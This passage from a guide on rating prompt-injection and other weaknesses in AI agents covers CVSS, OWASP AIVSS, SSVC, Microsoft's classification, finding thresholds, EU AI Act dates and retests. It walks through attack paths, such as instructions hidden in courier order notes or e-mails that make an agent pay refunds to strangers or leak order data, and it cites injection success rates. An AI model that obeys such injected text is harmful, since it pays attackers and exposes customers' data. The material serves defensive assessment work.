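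FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* starts from the same base values. Putting the system behind a firewall lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.7, and adding an intrusion prevention system lowers it to 7.7. If the system also runs only at certain times, the score stays at 7.7. CVSS has thousands of metric combinations but only 101 possible scores, so a real improvement can leave the score unchanged. FIRST recommends testing safeguards before adjusting the metrics for them.

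If nobody enters threat information, the calculation assumes that attackers have a working exploit, although FIRST estimates that only 3 to 5 per cent of published vulnerabilities have a known exploit.

CVSS fits the framework flaw well because the command works every time. It fits prompt injection less well because it has no metric for an attack's success rate. The "attack complexity" metric covers defences that the attacker must evade, and FIRST excludes the number of attempts from it. The "attack requirements" metric can record that an attack succeeds only occasionally, but it has just two values. An injection that works in 6 of 10 runs and one that works in 1 of 200 could therefore get the same score, so the assessor should report the success rate alongside the score.

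FIRST also excludes the number of affected customers and the money lost from CVSS, and no CVSS metric estimates how likely anyone is to attack this company. Even a CVSS-BTE score measures severity, which is only one input to a risk rating.

### OWASP's AIVSS

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for agents. The latest version appears to be 0.8, which Ken Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026) dates to 19 March 2026. AIVSS starts with a CVSS version 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do, because an agent that acts alone can turn a small flaw into a larger harm.

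The assessor scores ten amplification factors at 0, 0.5 or 1. The last two columns show possible scores for the running examples.

| Factor | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if | E-mail agent | Canteen chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | It acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 | 0 |
| Tools | It has none, or they only read | It has broad, powerful tools | 0.5 | 0 |
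| Language | It takes only structured input | Ordinary language directly drives its tools | 1 | 0.5 |
| Context | It ignores its surroundings | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0.5 | 0 |
| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same result | Results vary widely and guardrails are weak | 1 | 1 |
| Opacity | Staff can trace every decision | Staff can't trace why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | It has no memory | It remembers across sessions | 0.5 | 0 |
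| Identity | It uses one fixed account | It can switch roles or cross between customers' accounts | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It coordinates with many agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Its setup is fixed | It can change its tools or code | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | | **5.0** | **2.0** |

The score then follows from two equations:

uplift = (10 − CVSS base score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

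AIVSS = (CVSS base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the weakness, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit and 0.50 if no exploit is known. OWASP recommends 0.97 as the default because many attacks on agents are written in ordinary language and take little work to reuse. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that the organisation has validated.

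In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running assistant through conversation, and the assistant gives inaccurate results. The CVSS score is 2.1, the factors add up to 6.5, and nothing mitigates the attack:

uplift = 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

The flaw's rating has risen from low to high. The arithmetic is correct, but one of the inputs is doubtful. OWASP gives the assistant 1 for self-modification because it "updates its own goal state". Under the scoring guide, a 1 is for agents that can change their tools, control flow or code, and a 0.5 is for those that can change only their prompts or configuration. With 0.5, the factors add up to 6.0 and the score falls to 6.7, which changes the rating from high to medium.

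OWASP warns that the scores are ordinal, like the ranks above, so nobody should average them or treat 9.7 as worse than 9.4. But it also tells assessors to act on differences that cross a boundary, such as that between 6.8 and 7.2, and the recalculation shows that such a difference may come from one debatable judgement. The formula also treats the factor scores as if they measured distances. It adds half a point for memory to half a point for autonomy, although nothing shows that the two are equivalent.

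AIVSS scores also cluster near the top of the scale. The ten published examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4 but AIVSS scores from 7.1 to 10.0. Seven are rated critical and three high, although all ten assume weak or absent safeguards. Before mitigation, the formula never lowers a score. It raises the framework flaw's base score of 9.3 to 9.6 for the e-mail agent and 9.4 for the canteen chatbot, so both are rated critical. The chatbot would get 6.2 if the formula started from its environmental score of 5.3 instead of the base score.

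Strong safeguards reduce an AIVSS score by at most a third, a limit OWASP calls provisional, because OWASP holds that no mitigation can remove all the risk that agents add. The limit is reasonable for a filter that misses some injections. But a weakness with a base score of 9.3 would still score at least 6.2 even if the mail tool could send an order's details only to the customer's own address and the assessor had confirmed that this blocks the leak.

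The breakdown of the score can be more useful than the total. If most of the score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because fixing the technical flaw alone won't lower the risk much. In the changing-goal example, the uplift accounts for 5.0 of the 7.1 points.

### SSVC's decision trees

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces an action instead of a score. It comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities. The assessor answers a few questions, and each combination of answers leads to a decision. For organisations that run vulnerable software, the usual questions are whether attackers are exploiting the weakness, how exposed the system is, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how the attack would affect people and the organisation's mission.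 The possible decisions are to defer the repair, schedule it, do it sooner than the normal schedule, or do it immediately.

CERT/CC's version can also take CVSS metrics as input, but it uses decision tables to assign a severity such as "high" instead of a numerical score.

Organisations can adapt the trees. For prompt injection, a company might write this one:

| Has anyone shown the complete attack? | Who can supply the text? | Can staff undo the harm? | Action |
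|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Anyone | No | Restrict the tool today |
| Yes | Anyone | Yes | Repair within a week |
| Yes | Employees only | No | Repair within a week |
| Yes | Employees only | Yes | Repair in the next release |
| Not yet | Anyone or employees | Either | Finish the test |

If the assessor shows that a stranger can obtain another customer's order history, the company has to restrict the mail tool that day. Nobody needs to decide how many points a leak is worth, and managers can debate the deadlines before they are under pressure from a real case.

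A decision tree accounts only for the factors its questions cover. This one schedules the canteen chatbot's silly replies for repair in the next release because no question covers how serious the harm is. Adding one would fix that, but each added question multiplies the number of branches someone has to think through. OWASP is working with partners on an SSVC approach for agents and intends it to complement AIVSS scores.

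### Microsoft's severity classification

Microsoft's classification for vulnerabilities reported in its AI products rates prompt injection by what the attacker gains and what the victim has to do. An injection is "critical" if it lets the attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to do something, such as click once, the same injection is "important", one level lower. A separate entry covers attacks that only influence the model's output.

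Under this scheme, an e-mail that makes the agent send out another customer's order history is rated critical. If the agent only drafted the message and an employee had to click "send", the same e-mail would be rated important. If the employee doesn't read the drafts, requiring the click reduces the risk by less than the difference in ratings suggests.

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which introduced the original scheme, explains that severity depends on how a product uses the manipulated response. The scheme excluded attacks that affect only the attacker, so it would not cover an employee who tricks the canteen chatbot into insulting them.

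The classification is quick to apply because it needs few facts, but it leaves out the scale of the harm. An injection that leaks one order gets the same rating as one that leaks a million. A refund to the attacker's own account also fits the wording poorly, because the attacker isn't clearly acting on another user's behalf.

Some entries reflect a supplier's policy on which reports it will handle. The original announcement listed system prompt extraction as a vulnerability type, but Microsoft no longer considers it one. An assessor who finds a working access key in a system prompt still has a serious problem to report.

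### Whether assessors agree

A rating is of little use if it depends mainly on who did the scoring. NIST warns that experts who rely on their own experience could produce significantly different results unless each level has clear definitions or examples. It recommends recording the reason for each value and using tables to combine the values.

For AI systems, the evidence consists more of warnings than measurements. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that their scores rely heavily on the analyst's judgement and could vary between assessors, and they leave a study with several assessors to future work. In their case study, two reviewers independently judged whether each attack had succeeded and settled disagreements by discussion, but this process did not cover the risk ratings.

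Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, argue that subjective scoring leads organisations to underestimate risks because people tend to be optimistic, a first estimate influences later ones, and a high rating may delay a launch. They propose replacing direct guesses about likelihood and impact with 64 observable factors, such as how sensitive the data is, how large the attack surface is and how often security incidents have occurred. This should make the source of a disagreement easier to find, but it won't remove every disagreement. The AIVSS factors are also fairly specific, yet the self-modification score in the published example is still open to dispute.

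An organisation can measure agreement among its own assessors, but a simple percentage can be misleading. Suppose two assessors rate the same 20 conditions, and each rates 4 as high and 16 as medium. They agree on 14, or 70 per cent. But only one condition is rated high by both, out of seven that at least one of them rated high. Two people who assigned the same numbers of ratings at random would agree on 68 per cent on average. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

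κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.06

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce, so these assessors hardly agree at all.

Assessors should score each case separately before discussing it, so that the first opinion doesn't influence the others. They should then compare their inputs as well as their final ratings. If one assessor thinks the agent can edit customers' addresses and another doesn't, they can check. If they agree on the facts but disagree about what "moderate" means, they can add an example to the scale for next time.

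### Choosing a method

| Method | Inputs | Calculation | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and impact tables | Chance of an attempt, chance of harm, impact | Two lookup tables | Five levels of risk | A rare catastrophe and a frequent minor harm are both "low" |
| Multiplied ranks | Likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 | Multiplication | Score from 1 to 25 | Very different risks tie or come out in the wrong order |
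| CVSS | Features of the flaw, threat, environment | Published scoring formula | Score from 0 to 10 | People use the base score as if it described their own system |
| AIVSS | CVSS base score, ten factors, threat, safeguards | Uplift, then a reduction for safeguards | Score from 0 to 10 | Scores bunch at the top, and one debatable factor can change the level |
| SSVC | Answers to a few questions | Decision tree | An action | The tree ignores facts that no question covers |
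| Classification by attacker's gain | What the attacker gains, what the victim must do | Lookup | Severity level | It ignores the number of victims and the size of the loss |

Likelihood and impact tables best suit a system owner who must choose between repairing a weakness and accepting the risk, provided the report shows both inputs. Of the methods listed in the table, only this one and multiplied ranks directly rate how likely the harm is, and the only advantage of multiplied ranks is that they are simpler.

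CVSS suits known flaws in software components, and the score should account for the environment where the component runs. A team that has to assign hundreds of such flaws to a few possible deadlines may find SSVC faster. The AIVSS factors can help a designer decide which of an agent's powers to restrict, even if the team ignores the total score. A supplier often can't know how each customer uses its product, so it can use a scheme like Microsoft's to sort reports from outside researchers.

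None of these methods replaces the system impact level, which determines the required controls before anyone has found a weakness. Tools that apply fixed rules to a code repository can supply some of the technical inputs, but not the facts about how the system is used.

If two methods disagree, the assessor should compare their inputs, because averaging the results would hide the reason for the disagreement. For the framework flaw in the canteen chatbot, the CVSS base score is 9.3 and the AIVSS score is 9.4, both critical. The environmental score is 5.3, or medium, and NIST's tables give a very low risk. The critical ratings rest on the supplier's assumption that the flaw exposes valuable data and powerful tools. The assessor has checked that the chatbot has neither, so the very low rating should determine how urgent the repair is. The assessor should still keep the base score on file, because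 it shows what could happen if someone later gave the chatbot more tools.

Sometimes the methods give different ratings because nobody has checked a fact they depend on. If one rating assumes that the mail tool can email strangers and another assumes that it can't, the assessor should test the tool before choosing between them. If the test has to wait and the harm would be irreversible, the owner can restrict the tool in the meantime.

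People can also disagree about a rating after they agree on the facts. A very unlikely leak of every customer's data is a low risk in NIST's tables, but it would be critical under Microsoft's classification if it required no action by the victims. The two methods weigh likelihood differently, and no further test can show which weighting is right for the company. The assessor should give the owner both ratings and explain the difference.

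The assessor should also choose the main method before rating any conditions. Otherwise, someone who wants a system to launch on time could try several methods and report the most convenient result.

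## Deciding what becomes a finding and who must act

A rating shows how serious a condition is, but the assessor still has to decide whether anyone must act on it. That decision has five possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The condition alone leads to harm above the company's threshold, or breaches a mandatory requirement | The e-mail agent's system prompt contains a live database password, and the agent reveals it to strangers who ask |
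| Part of a combined finding | The condition is tolerable alone but forms a step in a path to harm above the threshold | Couriers can type any text into order notes, which the agent reads |
| Observation to watch | Nobody has to decide anything now, but a foreseeable change would alter that | The canteen chatbot's filter is at medium, which would matter if the chatbot gained a tool |
| No finding | The evidence shows that any harm stays below the threshold, and no mandatory requirement applies | The company stores its published delivery terms without encryption |
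| Unresolved for lack of context | A missing fact could change the outcome | Nobody knows whether the mail tool can send an order history to a stranger |

The assessor first checks for a breach of a mandatory requirement, because a breach needs a decision whatever the risk. Next, the assessor checks for missing facts, because a conclusion of "no finding" requires evidence, which an unanswered question doesn't provide.

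It is easy to set awkward results aside by labelling them observations or unresolved conditions. An observation therefore needs a named change that would reopen it and a person likely to notice that change. An unresolved condition needs the missing fact, someone who can supply it and a date. If the date passes without an answer, the gap becomes a finding, because the owner is running a system without knowing what it can do. FedRAMP similarly counts a cloud provider's out-of-date description of a control as a vulnerability, along with any failure in the provider's own process for detecting vulnerabilities.

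### Setting thresholds before the results

Thresholds need to be set in advance for the same reason as the rating method. If the company already knew that the e-mail agent paid a refund in 1.5 per cent of test runs, it could set the limit at 2 per cent so that the agent passed. Someone who wanted to delay the launch could choose 1 per cent so that it failed.

The system owner should approve the thresholds before testing starts, with the assessor's advice. For the e-mail agent, they might be:

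- Any complete path from an outsider to another customer's data is a finding.
- Any payment to someone other than the customer who placed the order is a finding.
- A rude or silly reply that only its recipient sees is not a finding.

These thresholds concern harm, so they don't depend on how many attacks the tester tried. A company that uses a success rate must also fix the number of tests. Suppose an agent passes a test if it resists 100 attacks, and each attack independently has a 1.5 per cent chance of success. The agent has a 22 per cent chance of passing one test. If the owner may take the test up to three times and keep the best result, the chance rises to 53 per cent.

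FedRAMP fixes its scale of harm in advance, based on the effect on government agencies that use a cloud service. N1 is a minimal effect, N2 is a narrow effect, N3 is a disruptive effect on one agency, N4 is a debilitating effect on one agency or a disruptive effect on several, and N5 is a debilitating effect on several. Recommended deadlines follow from the level, so people can argue about the level but can't negotiate a new deadline for each case. If a weakness is exploitable and reachable from the internet, a provider in FedRAMP's second-highest class of service has 2 days to reduce it at N5 and 16 days at N3.

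A threshold can turn out to be wrong, and no list covers every harm, so the assessor should be free to report a result below the threshold as a finding if they give a reason. Someone senior to the system owner should sign off on any threshold change that stops a condition from counting as a finding, and the report should show the outcome under both the old and new thresholds.

### When minor conditions form one path

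Suppose the assessor of the e-mail agent has three conditions with low ratings:

1. Couriers can type any text into order notes.
2. The prompt attack filter checks incoming mail but not the notes that the agent's tools fetch.
3. The agent can change the bank account for a refund before it pays.

Each rating has a sensible reason. The company knows its couriers, most hostile text would arrive by mail, and customers sometimes change banks. But together the conditions let a courier write an instruction in a note, have the agent read it unfiltered, and receive the refund.

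To find such paths, the assessor sorts the conditions by what each one gives an attacker, such as a way to supply text, a way past a safeguard or a useful power. Two conditions belong together if the first gives the attacker something the second requires. Weaknesses that only share a subject, such as passwords, don't form a path. The assessor then tests the whole path, in this example by planting a note in the test copy and checking the payment record.

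The combined finding gets its own rating, based on the harm the complete attack would cause and how likely that attack is. Adding up the three low ratings would be meaningless, and the combined finding isn't automatically severe. Few people can write order notes, and the log would identify the courier, so this attack is probably less likely than one by an anonymous stranger.

Seeing the whole path can also lead to a better repair. If the payment software sends refunds only to the account that paid for the order, both the courier's attack and the stranger's fail. The assessor keeps the three original entries because the other two conditions remain after the repair and could form part of another path.

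FedRAMP lists this kind of interaction among the factors providers should consider, including interactions with earlier weaknesses that the provider has partially or fully mitigated. Those earlier weaknesses are easy to forget, but a new weakness may remove the safeguard that made an old one harmless.

FedRAMP also recommends grouping affected resources so that a provider can deal with them together. If twelve aliases of an agent share the same weak guardrail, the owner needs one finding and one repair instead of twelve. The extra aliases don't make an attack worse unless they give the attacker access to something new.

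### Requirements that apply whatever the risk

Some conditions are findings even when the risk is very low. Suppose a company has agreed with its works council to delete employees' chatbot messages after 30 days, but the canteen chatbot keeps them for a year. This is a finding because the company is breaking the agreement, even though questions about the menu are hardly sensitive. Someone with authority has to shorten the storage period or renegotiate the agreement.

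GAO's *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits*, another part of its auditing standards, includes laws, regulations, contracts and grant agreements among the possible criteria for a finding. The assessor has to establish that any such requirement binds the organisation and covers the system being assessed. Prowler's rule about the filter is advice unless the company has adopted it or promised a customer to do so.

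A directive can be mandatory for one organisation and optional for another. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive that requires US federal agencies to repair high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the directive doesn't apply to federal contractors. However, CISA told agencies to review their contracts so that contractors who support or operate agency systems can ensure compliance. An assessor who works for such a contractor has to read the contract to find out what is mandatory.

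The report should state the duty and the risk separately, for example "required by the works council agreement; risk very low". Rating a paperwork breach "high" because the rule is mandatory would give it the same rating as an attack that pays out money. The report should still include the breach when the risk is low, because omitting it would take the decision away from the people entitled to make it.

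When a unit of the US Department of Commerce can't meet a requirement as written, the department's *Security and Privacy Assessment & Authorization (SPA&A) Handbook* allows a compensating control that gives equivalent or comparable protection. The unit must explain in writing why the protection is equivalent and formally accept the remaining risk. Commerce also has a waiver process for its own policies. Neither route exempts a company from a law, and departing from a contract requirement usually needs the other party's consent.

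### How use determines the law: the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, the security requirements for a system can depend on how it is used. The Act can classify a system as high-risk either because it is a safety component of certain regulated products or such a product itself (Annex I), or because it has one of the uses listed in Annex III.

Suppose an insurer buys the software behind the e-mail agent. According to William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, which discusses the European Commission's draft guidelines, the high-risk category for insurance covers systems that assess risks or set prices for individuals' life or health insurance, but not systems used only for claims management. The insurer could therefore run the same model behind the same medium filter in two departments and have different legal duties in each.

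Adding other functions doesn't necessarily change a system's classification. A system that prices life insurance remains high-risk if it also detects fraud, unless the fraud detection is a separate system with its own purpose. For credit scoring, however, McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* lists an exception for fraud detection. The "purpose" entry in the context record should list each function, since "insurance assistant" could describe either department's system.

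Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Lewis Silkin's *AI Contracts* quotes its requirement that they resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. That wording fits prompt injection well. But the measures only have to suit the risks and circumstances, and the Article doesn't prescribe a filter setting, so an assessor can't report "filter at medium" as a breach without explaining why medium is inadequate for this use.

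The explanation may require a lawyer's help. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, help with the earlier question of whether a system is high-risk. The draft guidelines are not binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Issue 6 draft high risk guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the date for the final version.

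Many documents still give 2 August 2026 as the start date for Annex III systems. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026, which the National Law Review describes, postponed it. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, sets these dates:

| High-risk system | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Use listed in Annex III, such as pricing life insurance | From 2 December 2027 |
| Product or safety component under Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
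| Already on the market or in service before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly from that date on |
| Intended for use by public authorities | Providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest |

In December 2026, a missing Article 15 measure in the insurer's pricing system is therefore not yet a breach of that Article. The assessor can record it as an observation with the 2027 date. If the insurer plans to launch the system in 2028 and has to choose its design now, the missing measure already needs a decision, so it becomes a finding. The weakness may also be a finding today if someone could exploit it to do serious harm.

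### What a written finding needs

A scanner-based report on the e-mail agent might read: "Prompt attack filter below maximum. Severity: high. Set the filter to HIGH." An owner who follows this advice would still have an agent that pays strangers, because 18 of the 200 injected e-mails in the earlier comparison passed the filter even at its highest setting. A useful version looks like this:

| Part | Entry |
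|---|---|
| Criterion | Threshold approved on 16 November: no outside message may cause a payment to anyone except the customer who placed the order |
| Condition | Version 14 pays refunds on a stranger's instruction, with no cap or approval step |
| Evidence | One e-mail from an outside account produced a refund in 6 of 10 runs; 39 others produced none in 390 runs. The test copy's payment records confirm the refunds |
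| Cause | A developer added the refund tool after the security review, and the change procedure doesn't require a new review |
| Effect in this use | A stranger can collect money repeatedly until staff notice |
| Context relied on | Public e-mail address and uncapped payment function, both confirmed on 2 December |
| Rating | High: likelihood high, impact high, for an attacker who keeps trying |
| Confidence | High that the attack works; medium on how often, because all the successes came from one e-mail |
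| Owner | Head of customer service decides; the payments team makes the change |
| Options | Pay only to the account that paid for the order; require approval for every refund; switch the refund tool off. A stronger filter would help but isn't enough |
| Deadline | Decision by 8 December, repair within a week of it |

Assessors leave out or guess the cause more often than any other part of a finding. GAO suggests checking whether the evidence convincingly supports the stated cause. "The filter was too weak" would be a poor explanation here, because the change procedure let the refund tool reach customers without a review. If the company repairs the tool but keeps that procedure, the next tool could also reach customers unreviewed.

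Confidence needs its own line because the rating doesn't show how sure the assessor is. For example, a leak of every customer's orders would be very harmful, but the assessor can't be sure it is possible if one step is untested. If the assessor merged harm and confidence into a single "medium", the owner might schedule a routine repair. With separate entries, the owner can see that the next job is to run the missing test.

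AWS's *Finding*, a reference page for the records of its AI penetration-testing service, also lists risk level and confidence as separate fields. Another field shows whether the service could reproduce the attack, and "not reproduced" is a separate value from "false positive". This distinction is useful for AI systems, where a genuine attack may fail on the second try. The record can include a script for repeating the attack and links to later retests. It has no field for who must decide, the deadline or when a risk acceptance expires, so a company has to record those elsewhere.

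The report's readers need enough detail to make a decision, but many don't need a working attack. FedRAMP requires providers to give enough information for a decision, but forbids them to irresponsibly disclose details that would probably lead to exploitation. For the e-mail agent, the exact text of the successful message can go in a restricted annex. The assessor should also tell the owner about the refunds on the day of the test. GAO notes that early communication can matter when a problem is significant and urgent.

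### The assessor's judgement and the official's decision

The assessor determines the facts about the system and how serious they are. An authorising official, who has the power to accept risk for the organisation, decides what to do about them. In a small company, this official may be the system owner. At the Department of Commerce, the official weighs risks to individuals, other organisations and the country as well as to the department, and can refuse to let a system operate.

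Keeping the assessor's job separate from the official's protects both people. If the official wants to keep uncapped refunds through the Christmas season, the rating stays high and the official signs a decision to accept a high risk. If the assessor lowered the rating to match the decision, nobody could later see what the official knew. The assessor can recommend switching off the refund tool but isn't responsible for the longer waits customers would then face for their money.

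The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI divides the work further, into four responsibilities that providers must allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). The commitment concerns systemic risks, which are far larger than wrong refunds, but the company with the e-mail agent could divide responsibility the same way. Its board would oversee the risk, the head of customer service would own it, the security team would support and monitor, and the assessor would provide assurance. The code also requires providers to give these people suitable resources, including access to information. For example, the assessor would need access to the payment log to give much assurance about refunds.

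Commerce allows a unit to assess itself. If the official doesn't require an independent assessor, they must review the security plan, the assessment report and all the repair plans before signing. For systems with personal data, a privacy official also reviews the package. If the two officials can't agree, the head of the agency decides. A company could use the same rule when the person who would accept a risk isn't the one whose data would leak.

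### From repair plan to retest

Commerce gives its units up to 30 days after the assessment report to write a plan for each weakness they couldn't repair during the assessment. The plan lists tasks, resources, milestones and completion dates. Writing a plan doesn't reduce the risk, so the owner of the e-mail agent may have to switch off the refund tool while the payments team works on the restriction.

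Closing a finding requires a test, and the number of trials depends on the repair. A rule in the payment software should refuse every refund to an unknown account, so a few direct attempts and a check for ways around the rule may be enough. If the company only strengthened the filter, the e-mail that worked before might still succeed 3 per cent of the time, down from 60. Ten runs would then have about a 74 per cent chance of producing no refund. The tester should run more trials and try new e-mails based on the same idea, since the stronger filter may block only the original wording.

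Commerce requires a test before a unit closes a repair plan, and it retests the affected controls if the unit closed the plan within the previous 12 months. The retest can catch repairs that someone later undid.

An official may instead accept the risk. A usable risk acceptance records the finding, the reason, the safeguards that must stay in place, the person who signed, and an expiry date. For example, once the payments team has restricted refunds to the original account, the head of customer service might leave the filter at medium until 31 March because the high setting held back 24 of 200 genuine complaints in the comparison. The acceptance would end early if anyone relaxed the payment restriction.

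FedRAMP requires providers to label a vulnerability "accepted" if they have not fully mitigated or repaired it, or will not do so, within 192 days of evaluating it. They must also explain why. This prevents a weakness from staying "in progress" for years, but the label can be required just because the deadline passed, so it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone decided to accept the risk.

Commerce limits an ordinary authorisation to three years, though systems under continuous monitoring can be exempt. A new authorising official must sign a new decision within 180 days of taking over. Three years is too long for most risk acceptances involving an AI agent, because its model, tools and data may all change within months. A shorter period, such as 90 days for a high risk, would require a review while the original evidence is still relevant.

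### Changes that reopen a decision

A system can change before a signed decision expires, so the owner and the assessor should agree on a list of changes that reopen earlier decisions, including decisions that a condition was not a finding.

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New model version or model settings | Attack success rates and any acceptance that relied on them |
| New tool, or more power for an existing one | Every path that used to end without harm |
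| New data source or input channel | Who can supply text, and whether the filter checks it |
| Wider permissions or a new account | What data the agent can reach and which actions it can take |
| New group of users or a new purpose | Impact, thresholds and legal requirements |
| Removal or weakening of a safeguard | Every finding that someone lowered or accepted because of it |
| New attack technique, or a real incident | Likelihood, and attacks that the earlier tests left out |

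When a fact changes, the assessor reopens only the decisions that depended on it. If the company gives the canteen chatbot a tool for ordering lunches, the assessor looks again at the chatbot's filter but doesn't have to repeat the check on message storage. The assessor can find the affected decisions quickly by searching the "context relied on" line of each finding for the fact that changed.

Commerce warns that changes by outside providers can be hard to detect. This applies to AI suppliers, who may update a model or filter without any action by the customer. The company can log the exact model name with each job and run a small, fixed set of attacks every week. A sudden change in the results would prompt a fuller test, although stable results wouldn't prove that nothing had changed.

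FedRAMP advises agencies that use a cloud service to review an accepted vulnerability when the provider adds it and when a change in their own use leads them to reassess the risk. This avoids much repeated reading, but it relies on someone noticing the new use, and an agency may not notice for months that its staff have started pasting medical records into an approved assistant.

### Owners who gain from a lower rating

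A high rating can delay a launch that the system owner has promised. The owner also knows the system better than the assessor, so an objection may be both convenient and correct. A good rule is to change a rating for new evidence but not for inconvenience. For example, the assessor can test an owner's claim that the payment software already blocks unknown accounts, whereas a launch planned for Monday is a reason for the official to consider accepting the risk.

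Several safeguards make an unjustified downgrade harder:

- The assessor reports to someone other than the system owner, who shouldn't control the assessor's pay or next contract either.
- The file keeps the old and new ratings, the evidence for the change and the name of the person who asked for it.
- A second assessor reviews large downgrades without first seeing the new rating.
- The authorising official sees every downgrade made in the weeks before a launch.

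GAO requires auditors to document a supervisor's review of the evidence before they release a report. FedRAMP has providers report past and current impact ratings so readers can see when a rating fell. It also warns that recklessly or deliberately misjudging exploitability will count against a provider's certification.

Software can create the same pressure less visibly. The AWS service has an "alignment agent" that can adjust a finding to a customer's preferences and record its reasons. This may help if the customer has explained that a server is only for testing, but it is risky if the customer just wants fewer high ratings. A company should therefore check whether each recorded reason includes a fact about the system.

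An assessor that sells repairs, or fears blame for missing something, also has a reason to rate every finding critical. The owner should have the right to a second opinion from someone who won't do the repair work.

### More alerts than people can review

AI tools now find weaknesses faster than many teams can examine them. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA linked its June directive partly to AI's effect on the number of vulnerabilities people identify. If a tool raises 300 alerts a day and the team can examine 40, the backlog grows by 1,300 in a five-day week. The team will ignore most alerts, even if nobody has chosen which ones.

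CADE's *CISA adopts risk-based approach to vulnerability remediation for federal agencies* lists the four factors the directive uses to set priorities, which closely resemble SSVC's usual questions. Agencies check CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities to judge whether attackers are exploiting a flaw. The catalogue covers software flaws, so it is less useful for a prompt injection against one company's agent. There, a team could ask whether the tool has supplied an attack that works in a test copy of the agent.

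Before anyone reads the alerts, the team can merge duplicates and require a reproducible attack or a named missing safeguard for each alert. An alert that lacks both goes back to the tool for more evidence. A person should still review such an alert if the system can pay money or send out personal data, because the tool may fail to reproduce an attack when its testing is not thorough enough.

The team should also read a random sample of the alerts it has dismissed. Suppose it dismissed 5,000 and finds no mistakes in a sample of 200. By the approximation used earlier for clean test runs, up to about 1.5 per cent of the dismissals, or roughly 75 alerts, could still be wrong. If the sample contains a serious mistake, the team should find out which rule dismissed that alert and review the other alerts that rule dismissed.

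Managers can make the problem worse by rewarding staff for the number of alerts they close. Coalfire's *FedRAMP NTC-0014*, an article by a firm that assesses cloud providers, reports critics' fear that FedRAMP's new rules could lead to a race to satisfy reporting requirements without improving security much. A better measure for the e-mail agent would be how many tested paths to a refund or a leak remain open, and for how long. One restriction in the payment software could close two of those paths, while closing 500 duplicate alerts about the filter wouldn't change the number still open.

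## A worked example: the same six measurements in two systems

In this invented case, an insurer buys one AI assistant and deploys it in two systems. System A uses a staff handbook to answer employees' questions about matters such as holidays and sick pay. Only the personnel office can edit the handbook, and the assistant has no tools. System B reads e-mail from the public, searches customer records, sends replies and pays refunds of up to €500 without anyone's approval.

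An assessor examines both systems in November 2026 and gets the same six results:

| Subject | Result in both systems | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | The model followed 6 of 200 | None |
| Service account (the account the software runs under) | It can write to all customer records | An account should have only the access its job needs |
| Log retention | 7 days | 90 days, mandatory for all the insurer's AI systems |
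| Model version | Not fixed, so the supplier can replace the model at any time | Advice to fix the version |
| Model interface (the address where other programs send text to the assistant) | Anyone on the internal network can use it without a login | Advice to require a login |
| Approval threshold | A person must approve refunds above €500 | Company policy sets the same limit, so this is a pass |

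The approval setting exists in System A too, although it has no refunds to control.

Before the tests, the insurer's authorising official approved two thresholds. A path to harm is a finding if its risk is moderate or higher in NIST's tables. A breach of a mandatory requirement is a finding regardless of its risk.

For the injection test, the testers wrote 200 different instructions to add a code word to the answer. They hid the instructions in copies of handbook pages for System A and in e-mails for System B, and ran each one once. The example simplifies by giving both systems the same success rate in such different settings. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt worked 17.8 per cent of the time when the model operated a graphical desktop. A rate of 3 per cent is realistic for e-mail. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar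 and Dobriban, 2026) tested agents on a real server with a live mailbox and found that between 2 and 20 per cent of 50 e-mail attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

### The arithmetic of 6 in 200

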